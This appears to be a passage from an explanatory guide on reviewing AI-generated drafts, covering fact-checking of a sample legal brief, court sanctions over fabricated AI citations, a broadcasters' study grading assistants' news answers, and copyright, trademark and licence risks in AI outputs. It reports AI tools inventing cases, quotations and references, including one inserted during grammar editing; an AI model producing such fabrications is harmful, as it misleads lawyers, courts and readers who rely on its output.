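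In Ms Hale's case, the reviewer finds that the deadline in the bylaws is actually "within 45 days after receipt of a written request and a signed promise to repay". Her email to the company is dated 13 March, not 3 March as in the draft. By 20 April only 38 days had passed, so the company was not yet late and the paragraph's main argument fails. The draft's arithmetic was correct, since 3 March to 20 April is 48 days, but both the starting date and the deadline were wrong.

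A reviewer should recalculate numbers as well as check that they match the source. Bove reports that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers grew more than 12-fold in three years, but the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277, which is only about tenfold. Both figures could be right, because a paper with three fake references counts once in a rate per paper and three times in a rate per reference. But a reviewer should query a draft that says the share of affected papers grew 12-fold.

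The Government of British Columbia also recommends checking a long output for consistency, because AI tools can contradict themselves. If the brief dates the request to 3 March on page 2 and 13 March on page 9, the reviewer knows that at least one date is wrong before opening any source. This check would miss a wrong date that is repeated throughout the brief. A quotation can also match its source exactly and still mislead because the draft omits the surrounding text.

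### Looking for omissions

Checking claims one by one doesn't reveal what a draft leaves out. Ms Hale's draft didn't mention the signed promise to repay. If she never sent one, the 45 days have not started, however long ago she wrote to the company. The reviewer noticed this condition only because it was in the same sentence of the bylaws as the deadline. If it had been in a different article, every claim in the paragraph could have matched its source and the brief would still have failed.

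A reviewer can find omissions by listing, before reading the draft, what a competent brief on advancement would cover, such as who qualifies, what they have to submit, when payment falls due and which decisions favour the company. The reviewer then marks off what the draft covers and investigates the rest. For Ms Hale, that includes searching for Delaware cases in which a company refused to pay and won. Her lawyer may have to disclose such a decision even if it hurts her case.

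The list is limited by its writer's knowledge. An ordinary employee can confirm that the figure in the bylaws is 45 days but probably wouldn't know to ask about a promise to repay. Even a specialist can't prove that the list is complete, so reviewers stop looking for omissions when they decide that more searching isn't worth the time.

### Rechecking after correction

The reviewer's corrections go back to the person or model that wrote the draft, and a new version arrives:

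> The company's bylaws require it to pay a director's legal expenses within 45 days of receiving a written request and a signed promise to repay. Ms Hale sent both on 13 March, and by 4 May, 52 days later, the company had paid nothing.

The new text corrects the deadline and the date of the request, but it adds two claims that nobody has checked. It says that Ms Hale sent the promise to repay on 13 March and that the company had still not paid by 4 May. The earlier evidence on payment only went up to 20 April. The reviewer needs a copy of the signed promise and Ms Hale's bank records before approving the new text.

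The brief that cited *Perconti* shows how a superficial correction can make an error harder to find. According to Will's order, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed the brief on 22 January 2026, and five days later the opposing side pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. He had deleted the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. He then insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments. A reviewer could have found that the first version's quotations were fake by searching for them. The second version turned them into paraphrases, which a reviewer can only check by reading the cases.

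According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the original brief's arguments, then gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check. He filed the brief without reading the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review. In November 2026, Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She did not penalize his firm, which had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and, as InternetUA's *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (2026) also reports, taught colleagues to use AI tools.

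Rechecking matters even when an edit seems to affect only the style. Topaz began his study after an AI tool he used to polish a paper's grammar and formatting inserted a fabricated reference. He missed it, and the journal found it a few weeks after he submitted the paper. Checking the references only before polishing would not have caught it. The safest order is to finish the AI editing first, compare the final text with the last version that someone checked, and treat every difference as a new claim.

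One error is also a reason to look for others like it. In the Mississippi case, the judge found two nonexistent cases in one of the plaintiff's briefs. A lawyer for the plaintiff then had every citation in his earlier filings checked, and reported more misstatements of law, including a fake quotation. One of the two nonexistent cases also appeared in another filing.

A court may reject a late correction. The Daily Record (2026) reports that a judge refused to consider a lawyer's mostly corrected brief, writing that "attorneys are not entitled to a second bite at the apple".

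### Where checking failed in court

The Mississippi case was a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer, Tom Withers, and the city of Aberdeen. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi listed six nonexistent cases, four cited in the city's filings and two in one of Withers's. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted filings with AI and a local lawyer who co-signed them. The out-of-state lawyers admitted they had not verified the authorities the AI supplied. The local lawyers admitted they had not reviewed the filings and said they didn't know their colleagues had used AI.

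Six searches in a legal database would have exposed all six fake cases, and four lawyers had the chance to run them. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* and Embry's *A Pox On Everyone’s House* (2026) report that the judge cancelled the trial and later removed all four lawyers from the case. Withers' out-of-state lawyer claimed she had not known AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. Two months after the hearing, she submitted two filings containing nonexistent cases and statutes to a bankruptcy court in Louisiana. She again admitted that she had not checked them.

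Local lawyers in other cases have fared better. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them, sparing the local lawyer. According to Law360 Pulse's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, he said that he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. His explanation may justify a lighter penalty, but like the local lawyers in Mississippi, he signed a filing without catching its fake authorities. Before an organisation counts a second signature as a second review, it should find out whether the second person opened the sources.

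Opposing parties can't be relied on to catch fake citations. The Mississippi judge raised the fake cases on her own initiative after failing to find them. In the case with eight fake citations, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania began drafting an order about them, then waited to see whether the other side would also use false citations. The other side used none, but it flagged only one nonexistent quotation.

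Damien Charlotin, a legal analyst, keeps a worldwide catalogue of decisions about inaccurate AI-generated material in court filings. Bove put the total at 1,459 in May 2026. Charlotin was seeing two or three such cases a month when he started the project about a year earlier, and around five a day by May. At that pace the catalogue would have passed 2,000 in September. It can include only cases in which someone noticed the problem and a court wrote about it, so it is weak evidence of how often lawyers file false citations. It also counts decisions rather than errors, and one lawyer's filings can contain many errors. An appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in a single Florida lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

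### Claims that no document can settle

Looking up a source is enough to settle most of the claims in Ms Hale's paragraph, but not all of them.

| Kind of claim | Example from the brief | Who can check it | When the reviewer can approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source settles it | The bylaws allow 45 days | Any careful reader with the bylaws | When the source says so |
| It needs specialist judgement | Delaware courts enforce such promises strictly | A lawyer who knows the Delaware decisions | When the lawyer can name decisions that support it and account for those that don't |
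| No available source settles it | No Delaware court has excused a delay of this length | Nobody, as worded | After someone narrows it to what a search can establish |

"Strictly" is a judgement about many decisions, so one case can't settle it, whether or not the company had to pay. Two competent lawyers could read the same decisions and disagree, so the reviewer should record both the verdict and the reasons for it. A computer can check some complicated mathematical arguments line by line, but for most specialist claims, the best available evidence is a qualified person's reasoning.

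The last sentence of the brief, which claims that no Delaware court has ever excused such a delay, is harder to check. Databases hold written decisions, but judges sometimes rule orally, and many disputes settle before any ruling. The reviewer could search for a week and still be unable to confirm the claim. If counsel has looked, it would be accurate to write that "counsel has found no published Delaware decision excusing a delay of this length". The reviewer can verify this weaker claim from a record of the databases and search terms. Predictions and statements about people's private motives should be narrowed in a similar way. If a narrower version would be too weak to be useful, the reviewer should delete the sentence.

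### How journalists graded news answers

When many reviewers judge AI outputs, they need a common way to record problems, from a wrong date to missing context. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC developed one for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages.

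The journalists judged each answer on several criteria, including whether it was accurate, was supported by its sources, distinguished opinion from fact, and gave enough context. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. In the legal example, opening the source is the check on sourcing, and searching for omissions is the check on context. Ms Hale's original paragraph would fail on accuracy because of the deadline, on sourcing because of *Perconti*, and on context because of the missing promise to repay.

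Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, though not necessarily a factual error. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. These figures add up to more than 45% because many answers had more than one kind of issue. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. A single score would have made this sourcing problem look like much lower accuracy.

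An earlier BBC round, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the later study. The later answers date from the spring of 2025 and came from free versions of the assistants, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. An organisation could still have its own reviewers apply the same grading criteria to find out whether its drafts mostly contain false statements, which call for better fact-checking, or true statements with bad citations, which call for someone to open the sources.

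When reviewers grade whole answers, a long answer with one serious error among 30 claims receives the same mark as a short answer with one among three. The grades are useful for comparing tools or finding common weaknesses, but before publishing an answer, an editor still needs to know which of its claims are wrong.

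## When resemblance to existing work is infringement

Publishing an output can infringe someone's rights even if every claim in it is accurate. When a search finds a similar work, an intellectual property reviewer has to decide whether the similarities are unlawful. A weaker resemblance can infringe when a stronger one doesn't, if it consists of the parts that the law protects.

Suppose an image model draws a mascot for the cheese shop's brochure, a mouse in a striped apron that winks and balances a wheel of Gouda on its tail. A search finds a picture book in which another mouse in an apron winks and balances a cheese on its tail. The shop's owner has never seen the book.

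### Copying and filtering in US law

In the United States, the book's illustrator would have to prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the shop copied protected expression, which does not include a work's ideas, facts or stock elements. The court would first ask whether the shop copied anything from her work, and then whether it copied enough protected expression for the copying to be unlawful.

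Infringement requires actual copying, so two artists who independently draw the same mouse don't infringe each other's copyright. Without direct evidence, courts infer copying from the defendant's access to the earlier work and from similarities that coincidence is unlikely to explain. Access is harder to judge with AI because the model may have trained on a book the defendant never saw. A cautious reviewer assumes that the training data included anything available on the public web.

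Finding out for certain whether a model was trained on a particular work can take a lawsuit, because a reviewer can't force the developer to disclose its training data. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the image-generator company Midjourney in a federal court in California. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image models and its video model. A named person must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that Midjourney left nothing out. The first studios sued in June 2025, and the court approved this arrangement in September 2026.

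Next, the reviewer filters out everything in the earlier work that copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, such as a mouse that likes cheese, stock elements, such as a shopkeeper's apron, and facts. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a publisher to copy names and numbers from another company's alphabetical phone directory because nothing about the listings was original.

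After filtering, the illustrator may still have rights in how she drew the mouse's face and in her particular combination of wink, apron, tail and cheese. Copyright can protect a combination even when it protects none of the parts. In 1970, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that one company's greeting cards infringed another's, even though anyone could use most of the shared elements individually.

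Filtering can end a case before trial. The heirs of a journalist whose magazine article inspired *Top Gun* sued Paramount over the film's sequel and lost without reaching a jury. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit's January 2026 decision against them as a strict application of filtering. Filtering is also why a percentage from an image-matching tool can't determine whether a work infringes. Two drawings could match over 90% of their area and share only elements that filtering would remove, such as a mouse, an apron and a white background.

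### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

If the works still have protected elements in common, the reviewer has to judge whether they are substantially similar. In US law, this means that one work takes enough protected expression from the other to infringe. Federal appeals courts judge this in different ways. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes Hollywood and much of the AI industry, uses two tests, and a rights holder has to satisfy both.

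The extrinsic test is an objective comparison of the protected elements. Experts may testify on it, so an illustrator could explain which features of the mouse are conventional in children's books and which are particular to this one. A judge can also decide it without a jury when the answer is clear. The intrinsic test is whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel". At a jury trial, only the jury can decide this, without help from experts.

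The usual argument for asking ordinary people goes back to *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 case about popular songs decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The court reasoned that the composer's interest was in the money from pleasing lay listeners, so those listeners should judge whether the defendant had taken what pleased them. On this view, an expert may notice borrowings that don't matter to anyone who buys the work.

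In the Ninth Circuit case *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), the jury's impression conflicted with the evidence of copying. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, gave a friend a free tattoo of the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis. She traced a 1989 photograph by Jeffrey Sedlik to make a stencil, then shaded the tattoo by hand with the photograph beside her. Sedlik had posed Davis with a finger gesture meant to suggest musical notes, directed his expression, arranged his hair and chosen the lighting. Copyright protects a photographer's selection and arrangement of elements like these, though not Davis's face itself.

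Nobody disputed that Von Drachenberg had copied the photograph. Her shop had advertised the tattoo as "100% exactly the same as the reference". At trial she pointed to differences, including the movement she added to the hair and the black background she left out. The jury examined the tattoo on the friend's arm and found it was not substantially similar to the photograph. It found the same of her sketch and four social media posts.

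Four other posts showed the photograph itself, and the defendants conceded that these were substantially similar. The jury found that they were fair use, a defence that permits some copying depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Publishing substantially similar material can therefore be lawful.

On 2 January 2026, three appeal judges upheld the verdict. The judges didn't need to consider the extrinsic test because the jury had found no intrinsic similarity. But two of them, Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, wrote that the tattoo did infringe and that precedent prevented them from saying so in the judgment.

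Wardlaw argued that "total concept and feel" contradicts the Copyright Act, which expressly denies protection to concepts. She added that untrained observers can miss similarities between works in different media, such as a photograph and a tattoo. She would drop the test and concentrate on filtering.

Johnstone traced how the test changed. In the greeting card case, the phrase referred to the cards' original combination of elements. A 1977 decision about a McDonald's character assigned similarity of ideas to the extrinsic test and similarity of expression to the intrinsic test. Later decisions gradually moved more of the analysis of expression into the extrinsic test, and by 1990 the intrinsic test had become a subjective reaction with no legal content.

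He also objected that the test favours defendants. A defendant can win before trial by showing that the works share no protected elements, and can challenge an infringement verdict on the same ground. A rights holder who loses on the intrinsic test has almost no way to appeal, and Johnstone noted that the Ninth Circuit had never reversed such a verdict.

Chief Judge Murguia's order in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), issued on 9 June, granted a rehearing by a larger panel and vacated the January opinion, which no longer counts as precedent. Sedlik's lawyer asked the judges on 29 September to abolish the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The court had not announced a decision by the start of December. Trial courts in the Ninth Circuit must still apply the two tests because they come from older cases.

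### Why an expert can only estimate the risk

An expert can be fairly confident that one work does not infringe another if they share no protected elements, because a judge can dismiss a claim on that basis. If they do share protected elements, the result may depend on the impressions of jurors, whom experts may not advise. In *Sedlik*, the jury found no infringement despite tracing, admitted similarities and a boast of exact copying.

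The expert can still estimate the risk. Suppose she puts the chance that a court would find copying of the picture-book mouse at 90%. If it did, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the illustrator would satisfy the extrinsic test, then a 50% chance that a jury would find the same concept and feel, and then a 90% chance that a fair use defence would fail. The probability that the shop would lose is:

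0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 28%

If the Ninth Circuit abolished the intrinsic test and changed nothing else, the probability for the same drawing would double to about 57%. The reviewer's conclusion today could therefore be out of date before the brochure is reprinted.

These inputs are opinions, and another competent lawyer might choose lower ones and get 15%. They also concern only one book. To certify that the mouse infringes nothing, the expert would have to rule out infringement of every work the search missed, in every country where the shop distributes the brochure. She can instead sign a report that names the works she compared, lists the protected elements they share with the output, and estimates the remaining risk under one country's law.

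### Lyrics and news articles in Europe

European Union law has no intrinsic test. In *Mio* and *konektra*, two furniture disputes decided together in December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that infringement depends on whether the later object recognisably reproduces creative elements of the earlier one, and that the overall impression is not decisive. Wardlaw's proposal would bring the Ninth Circuit closer to this approach, though national courts in Europe still have to decide which elements are creative and whether they are recognisable.

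Song lyrics are easy to compare with AI output. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA alleged that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT, on the lyrics without a licence. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The lyrics were recognisable in ChatGPT's answers, and the court also treated the model's memorisation of them as a reproduction in itself.

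Because the prompts were simple, the court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. Hitz (2026), in *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)*, summarises the result as making operators liable when simple prompts produce full lyrics. This reasoning is less helpful to a user who pastes in half a song and asks for the rest, since that user has contributed much more to the copy.

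The judgment covers only nine songs and is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a first reaction from a technology law blog, finds some parts of the reasoning helpful and others unconvincing.

The same Munich court reached a similar result for music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which sells an AI music generator. Suno didn't dispute that it had trained a model on the six well-known works at issue, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, relatively simple prompts were enough to make the system reproduce them. The law firm CMS reports that Suno attributed the outputs mainly to GEMA's own prompts, but the court held that Suno had infringed by making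 the songs available to users. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the court held the provider liable, not the user, and that this judgment isn't final either.

Neither decision makes it safe for a customer to publish the lyrics. The court decided who was responsible when the chatbot or music generator delivered the work to a user. A user who then prints the lyrics on a poster makes a new copy. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that GEMA also wants licence fees for what users do with outputs, such as making them available to the public.

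In C-250/25, the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, the Hungarian publisher Like Company complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced articles from its websites. It relies on an EU right that protects press publishers against online services that reuse their publications. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court before it rules, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers that a chatbot can infringe this right in certain circumstances when it retrieves articles in real time and reuses them in its answers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

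Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, identifies the two ways as getting past a paywall and giving an answer that follows an article's phrasing closely enough for readers to skip the article. The facts in the article remain free to use. This kind of output is easier to check than most because a chatbot that searched the web will often link to the pages it used, and a reviewer who opens an article to check a fact can also compare its wording with the draft's.

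The opinion doesn't bind the court, which had not ruled by early December. The Munich court expected C-250/25 to clarify how EU copyright law applies to language models, but that question may stay open. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advises the judges not to answer the questions about training. He considers them hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. He still discusses training, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional.

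### Trade marks, patents and software licences

Even if a copyright lawyer clears the mouse, the rest of the brochure may still infringe other rights. Those rights protect different things, and some can be infringed without copying.

| Right | What the reviewer compares | Is independent creation a defence? | Who should review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The output and the protected expression in an earlier work | Yes | A copyright lawyer, with a practitioner of the art form |
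| Trade mark | The sign as customers will see it and marks already in use for related goods | No | A trade mark lawyer |
| Patent | The product or process and every element of a patent claim | Generally no | A patent attorney, with an engineer in the field |
| Software licence | The way the business uses copied code and the conditions its owner set | Yes, since the licence matters only if the code was copied | An engineer who can trace the code and a lawyer who knows open-source licences |

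Trade mark law mainly protects customers' ability to tell who made something. The rival cheese seller could therefore object to the shop's slogan even if the model had never encountered the rival's trade mark. In a close case, the lawyer may commission a survey to find out whether shoppers would confuse the two businesses.

AI systems can also reproduce trade marks that nobody requested. Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some early versions of the generator had produced pictures with distorted watermarks from Getty and its iStock brand. In November 2025, the High Court found that a few of these pictures infringed Getty's trade marks, and it held Stability, rather than its users, responsible for the watermarks. The judge said her findings concerned the past and were extremely limited in scope.

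During the trial, Getty dropped its claim that the outputs infringed copyright, so the court didn't rule on whether the pictures themselves were lawful. Traces of a watermark are a problem if the business publishes them, and they also suggest to a reviewer that the model may have reproduced more of a photograph. Retouching the watermark would solve only the first problem.

Patents rarely matter for a brochure, but they can matter a great deal for code or product designs. If a model designs a cheese cutter for the shop to sell, the patent attorney has to find patents still in force and compare the cutter with their claims, the numbered sentences that define an invention. The cutter literally infringes a patent only if it contains every element of at least one claim. Two cutters that look nothing alike can therefore fall under the same patent. A designer can sometimes avoid infringement by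 changing a single part.

When a coding model reproduces code from an open-source project, say 40 lines, reviewers also need to check the project's licence, which lets anyone copy the code on certain conditions. Some licences require only that the owner's name and the licence text stay with the code. The GNU General Public License can require a company that distributes a program containing the code to offer the whole program's source code under the same licence. The engineer finds out where the lines came from and how the product uses them, and the lawyer decides which conditions apply. Rewriting the lines is often the cheapest solution.

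### Who pays when an output infringes

A business that publishes an infringing output is usually the easiest party to sue. In the United States, anyone who copies or distributes protected expression without permission can be liable, even if they didn't know about the earlier work. The cheese shop couldn't defend itself by proving that its owner had never seen the picture book and that a machine drew the mouse.

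What the shop knew does affect how much it pays. If the illustrator registered her copyright in time, she can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of financial loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the shop had no reason to think it was infringing. A dated record of a careful review supports the shop's good faith, but a record that the owner printed the brochure despite the reviewer's objection is evidence against it.

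The illustrator might also be able to recover from the company behind the model, but this is less certain in the United States than in Munich. In the Midjourney case, the studios accuse the company of infringing their copyrights directly and of contributing to infringement by its users. In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to reject the second claim, citing a March Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' response that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The motion was pending in mid-October, and no court has yet decided whether Midjourney's pictures of the studios' characters infringe.

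If Midjourney won on contributory liability, the studios could still pursue their direct infringement claim. But if AI companies generally escaped liability for what their users generate, rights holders would have more reason to sue the businesses that publish the outputs.

### What vendors promise to cover

Many AI vendors offer their paying business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them against certain legal claims and pay the resulting judgment or settlement. Microsoft announced one for its Copilot products in September 2023, and Google and OpenAI followed within about two months. Vendors revise these promises often, and the terms vary by plan. Still, the main terms in 2025 were similar enough to show what a reviewer should look for in the current contract.

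OpenAI's terms for business customers covered claims that an output infringed someone's intellectual property. They excluded cases where the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored or switched off OpenAI's filters and citation features, or lacked the right to use what it put into the prompt. Anthropic's commercial terms had similar exceptions for inputs and known infringement. Microsoft protected customers only if they used the safety systems built into its products. People on free consumer plans generally had no such cover.

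Both OpenAI and Anthropic excluded trade mark claims that arose from a customer's use of an output in trade or commerce. Anthropic also excluded claims that a customer had practised a patented invention contained in an output. The cheese shop might therefore have cover for the mouse but not the slogan, and it could also bear the risk for a cheese cutter designed by the model. When legal time is limited, these exclusions are a good reason to review slogans, logos and product names first.

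Editing an output can also put the indemnity at risk. OpenAI's exceptions included outputs that the customer had modified or combined with other companies' products, and Anthropic's included the customer's own modifications. Correcting the Gouda statistic or placing the mouse on a new background modifies the brochure. Whether such an exception applies depends on the contract's wording and on whether the change is related to the claim. The business should still edit its drafts, but it should keep the original output and a record of each change so that it can show that the disputed part came from the model.

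An expert review can give the vendor grounds to invoke the exception for known infringement. Suppose the lawyer reports a 28% chance of losing to the illustrator, and the owner prints the mouse anyway. If the illustrator sues, the vendor can use that report to argue that the shop should have known the output was likely to infringe. Skipping the review wouldn't reliably avoid the problem, because "should have known" can also include a resemblance that the shop could easily have discovered. Once an expert has raised a serious objection, the business is safer if it changes the drawing, buys a licence or gets the vendor's written agreement that the cover still applies.

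Even a valid indemnity covers only the losses it lists, so the shop may still have to pay to pulp 10,000 brochures and design a new mascot. Vendors also usually require prompt notice of a claim and control over the defence, so a shop that negotiates with the illustrator on its own may lose its cover.

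## Finding the sources an output may have copied

Before an expert can compare the shop's mouse with the mouse in a picture book, someone has to find the book. This is harder than looking up a factual claim, because a copied passage or picture usually comes without a source, and the source could be almost any published work.

The model's training data is the natural place to search, but most developers keep it secret. The studios suing Midjourney needed a lawsuit to get a copy. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the New York Times and other news organisations accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. If they are right, OpenAI has the tools for the most useful search, but reviewers outside the company can't use them.

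Even with full access to a model's training text, a reviewer could miss the source of an output. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained fairly small language models on text that shared no word sequences of a set length with a chosen passage. The models could still complete the passage word for word, so a reviewer who searched only that training text for the passage would have found nothing.

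Reviewers search published works for matches, but they can search only some of them. Many books, paywalled articles, private code and old recordings don't appear in any public index. When a search finds no match, the reviewer should write "no match found in these collections on this date" rather than "original".

### Searching step by step

Suppose the cheese shop's owner asks a model for a short story about the mouse, now called Pip, for the back of the brochure. In the draft, Pip sweeps up the holes from the cheese every night and keeps them in a jar. A girl buys a hole, plants it in her garden and grows a moon.

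The reviewer starts by asking the owner for the prompt, the name and version of the model, and everything the owner pasted in, uploaded or linked to. This reference material is the most likely source of copying and the easiest to check. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a test in which language models wrote research papers from only the titles and abstracts of existing ones. GPT-4o's papers overlapped slightly more with the originals, probably because it nearly copied the abstracts.

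The prompt also matters if it names an author. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compares several models' imitations of particular writers. Gemini 3 Pro reused between 690 and 743 sentences exactly, while GPT-5.2 Pro and Grok 4.1 reused between 1 and 13. If Pip's owner asked for a story in the style of a living children's author, the reviewer should check that author's books first, and more thoroughly for models that tend to copy more. Whether the model took a sentence from memory or from a sample in the prompt makes no difference to the brochure.

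The reviewer next searches for exact matches by putting the output's most unusual phrases in quotation marks and entering them in a web search engine, a book search and any relevant archive. Commercial plagiarism checkers do the same for a whole document.

Short matches are weak evidence of copying. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared ordinary sentences with training data that didn't contain them. The longest shared run averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens (words or parts of words), but the maximum was 49. They treat 50 tokens, roughly 35 words, as the point where a match probably isn't chance. This threshold is sensible for suspecting memorisation, but the law sets no minimum length. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract from a newspaper article could be protected if it expressed the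 author's own intellectual creation.

The exact search finds nothing for Pip's story, so the reviewer searches for paraphrases by describing the story in plain words, such as "picture book mouse collects holes from cheese", and trying synonyms. A language model with web access can suggest candidates, but the reviewer has to open each one. The reviewer can also ask a children's librarian, who may remember a plot that no search engine indexes. In this case, the librarian recalls a book in which a mouse bottles the gaps in a Gouda and sells one to a boy, who buries it and grows a moon.

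The reviewer lists what the two stories have in common and strikes out what copyright doesn't protect, which here is the mouse, the cheese shop and the bedtime setting. That leaves the bottled holes, the child customer and the planted hole that grows into a moon, in the same order as in the book. The stories have no matching sentences, but copyright can protect a particular sequence of invented events.

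Because this is a close case, the reviewer sends it to counsel with both texts, the list, the prompt and a record of the searches. The owner could also avoid the legal question by asking for a different plot. That would probably cost less than a lawyer's opinion for a 150-word story, but it may not for a finished advertising campaign.

### Images, music and code

The order of work stays the same for other media, but the search tools and the experts change. For a picture, the reviewer uploads the whole image and then crops of it to a reverse image search, since a crop of the mouse's face may find a match that the full brochure page doesn't. These tools are good at finding copies and lightly edited versions but do worse when a model has drawn the same character in a new pose, so the reviewer should also run text searches and ask an illustrator. A garbled signature in a corner is a reason to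 search further. If the picture will serve as a logo, a trade mark lawyer searches the registers, some of which accept an image as the query.

Song-recognition apps rely on audio fingerprinting, which identifies a particular recording. It may miss the same tune sung by someone else at a different tempo, which is how a copied tune is likely to appear in an AI-generated jingle. Tools that search by melody, including some that let the user hum, can find some of these matches. A musicologist then puts the generated tune and the possible source in the same key, compares their pitches, rhythms and harmonies, and disregards common scales and chord progressions. The reviewer can search lyrics like any other text.

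A song usually carries separate copyrights in the composition and the recording. In the United States, a soundalike that copies none of the actual recorded sounds doesn't infringe the recording, but it can still infringe the composition. A musicologist reviewing an AI-generated jingle therefore has to record which of the two it resembles.

Code is the easiest medium to search for exact copies, because so much of it is public and indexed. Some coding assistants include a code-matching filter. GitHub Copilot's filter can compare a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. Depending on the settings, it blocks a match or lists the projects where the code appears and their licences.

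An organisation should switch on a filter that looks for nearly identical text, but it can't rely on the filter alone, which can miss code with renamed variables and can't find code outside its index. Tools that ignore names and layout and compare the structure of two programs catch some of the copied code it misses. They also raise more false alarms, since many short routines can sensibly be written in only a few ways. An engineer has to judge whether a match reflects a programmer's choices or only what the task requires.

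Once there is a match, the engineer looks for the earliest version of the code, because programmers copy from one another and the project listed by the filter may have dropped or replaced the original licence. The engineer records the original file, its version and its licence, then passes the licence's conditions to a lawyer. Before a release, software can scan a whole product for open-source components and licence texts. A licence notice in generated code may name the wrong owner, so the engineer should still trace the lines below it.

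### When experts went looking for copied research

Exact matching can't find a source that a model has thoroughly reworded. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested how often experts could find such sources in AI-written research. They recruited 13 researchers in natural language processing, most of them PhD students or recent graduates, and told them to presume the documents contained plagiarism and to search for it.

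The experts examined 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them, all research proposals on 12 topics the experts had named as their specialities. For each topic, an expert received five proposals and chose three. The other 14 documents were showcase examples from earlier projects: four proposals from a study led by Chenglei Si and ten papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist.

The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the people who wrote the supposed source papers and adjusted the score after they replied.

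| Score | What it means | Documents | Of these, checked with source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point by point | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact correspondence | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance; mostly new | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. The source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The total rises to 18 (36%) with six more documents whose source authors couldn't be reached.

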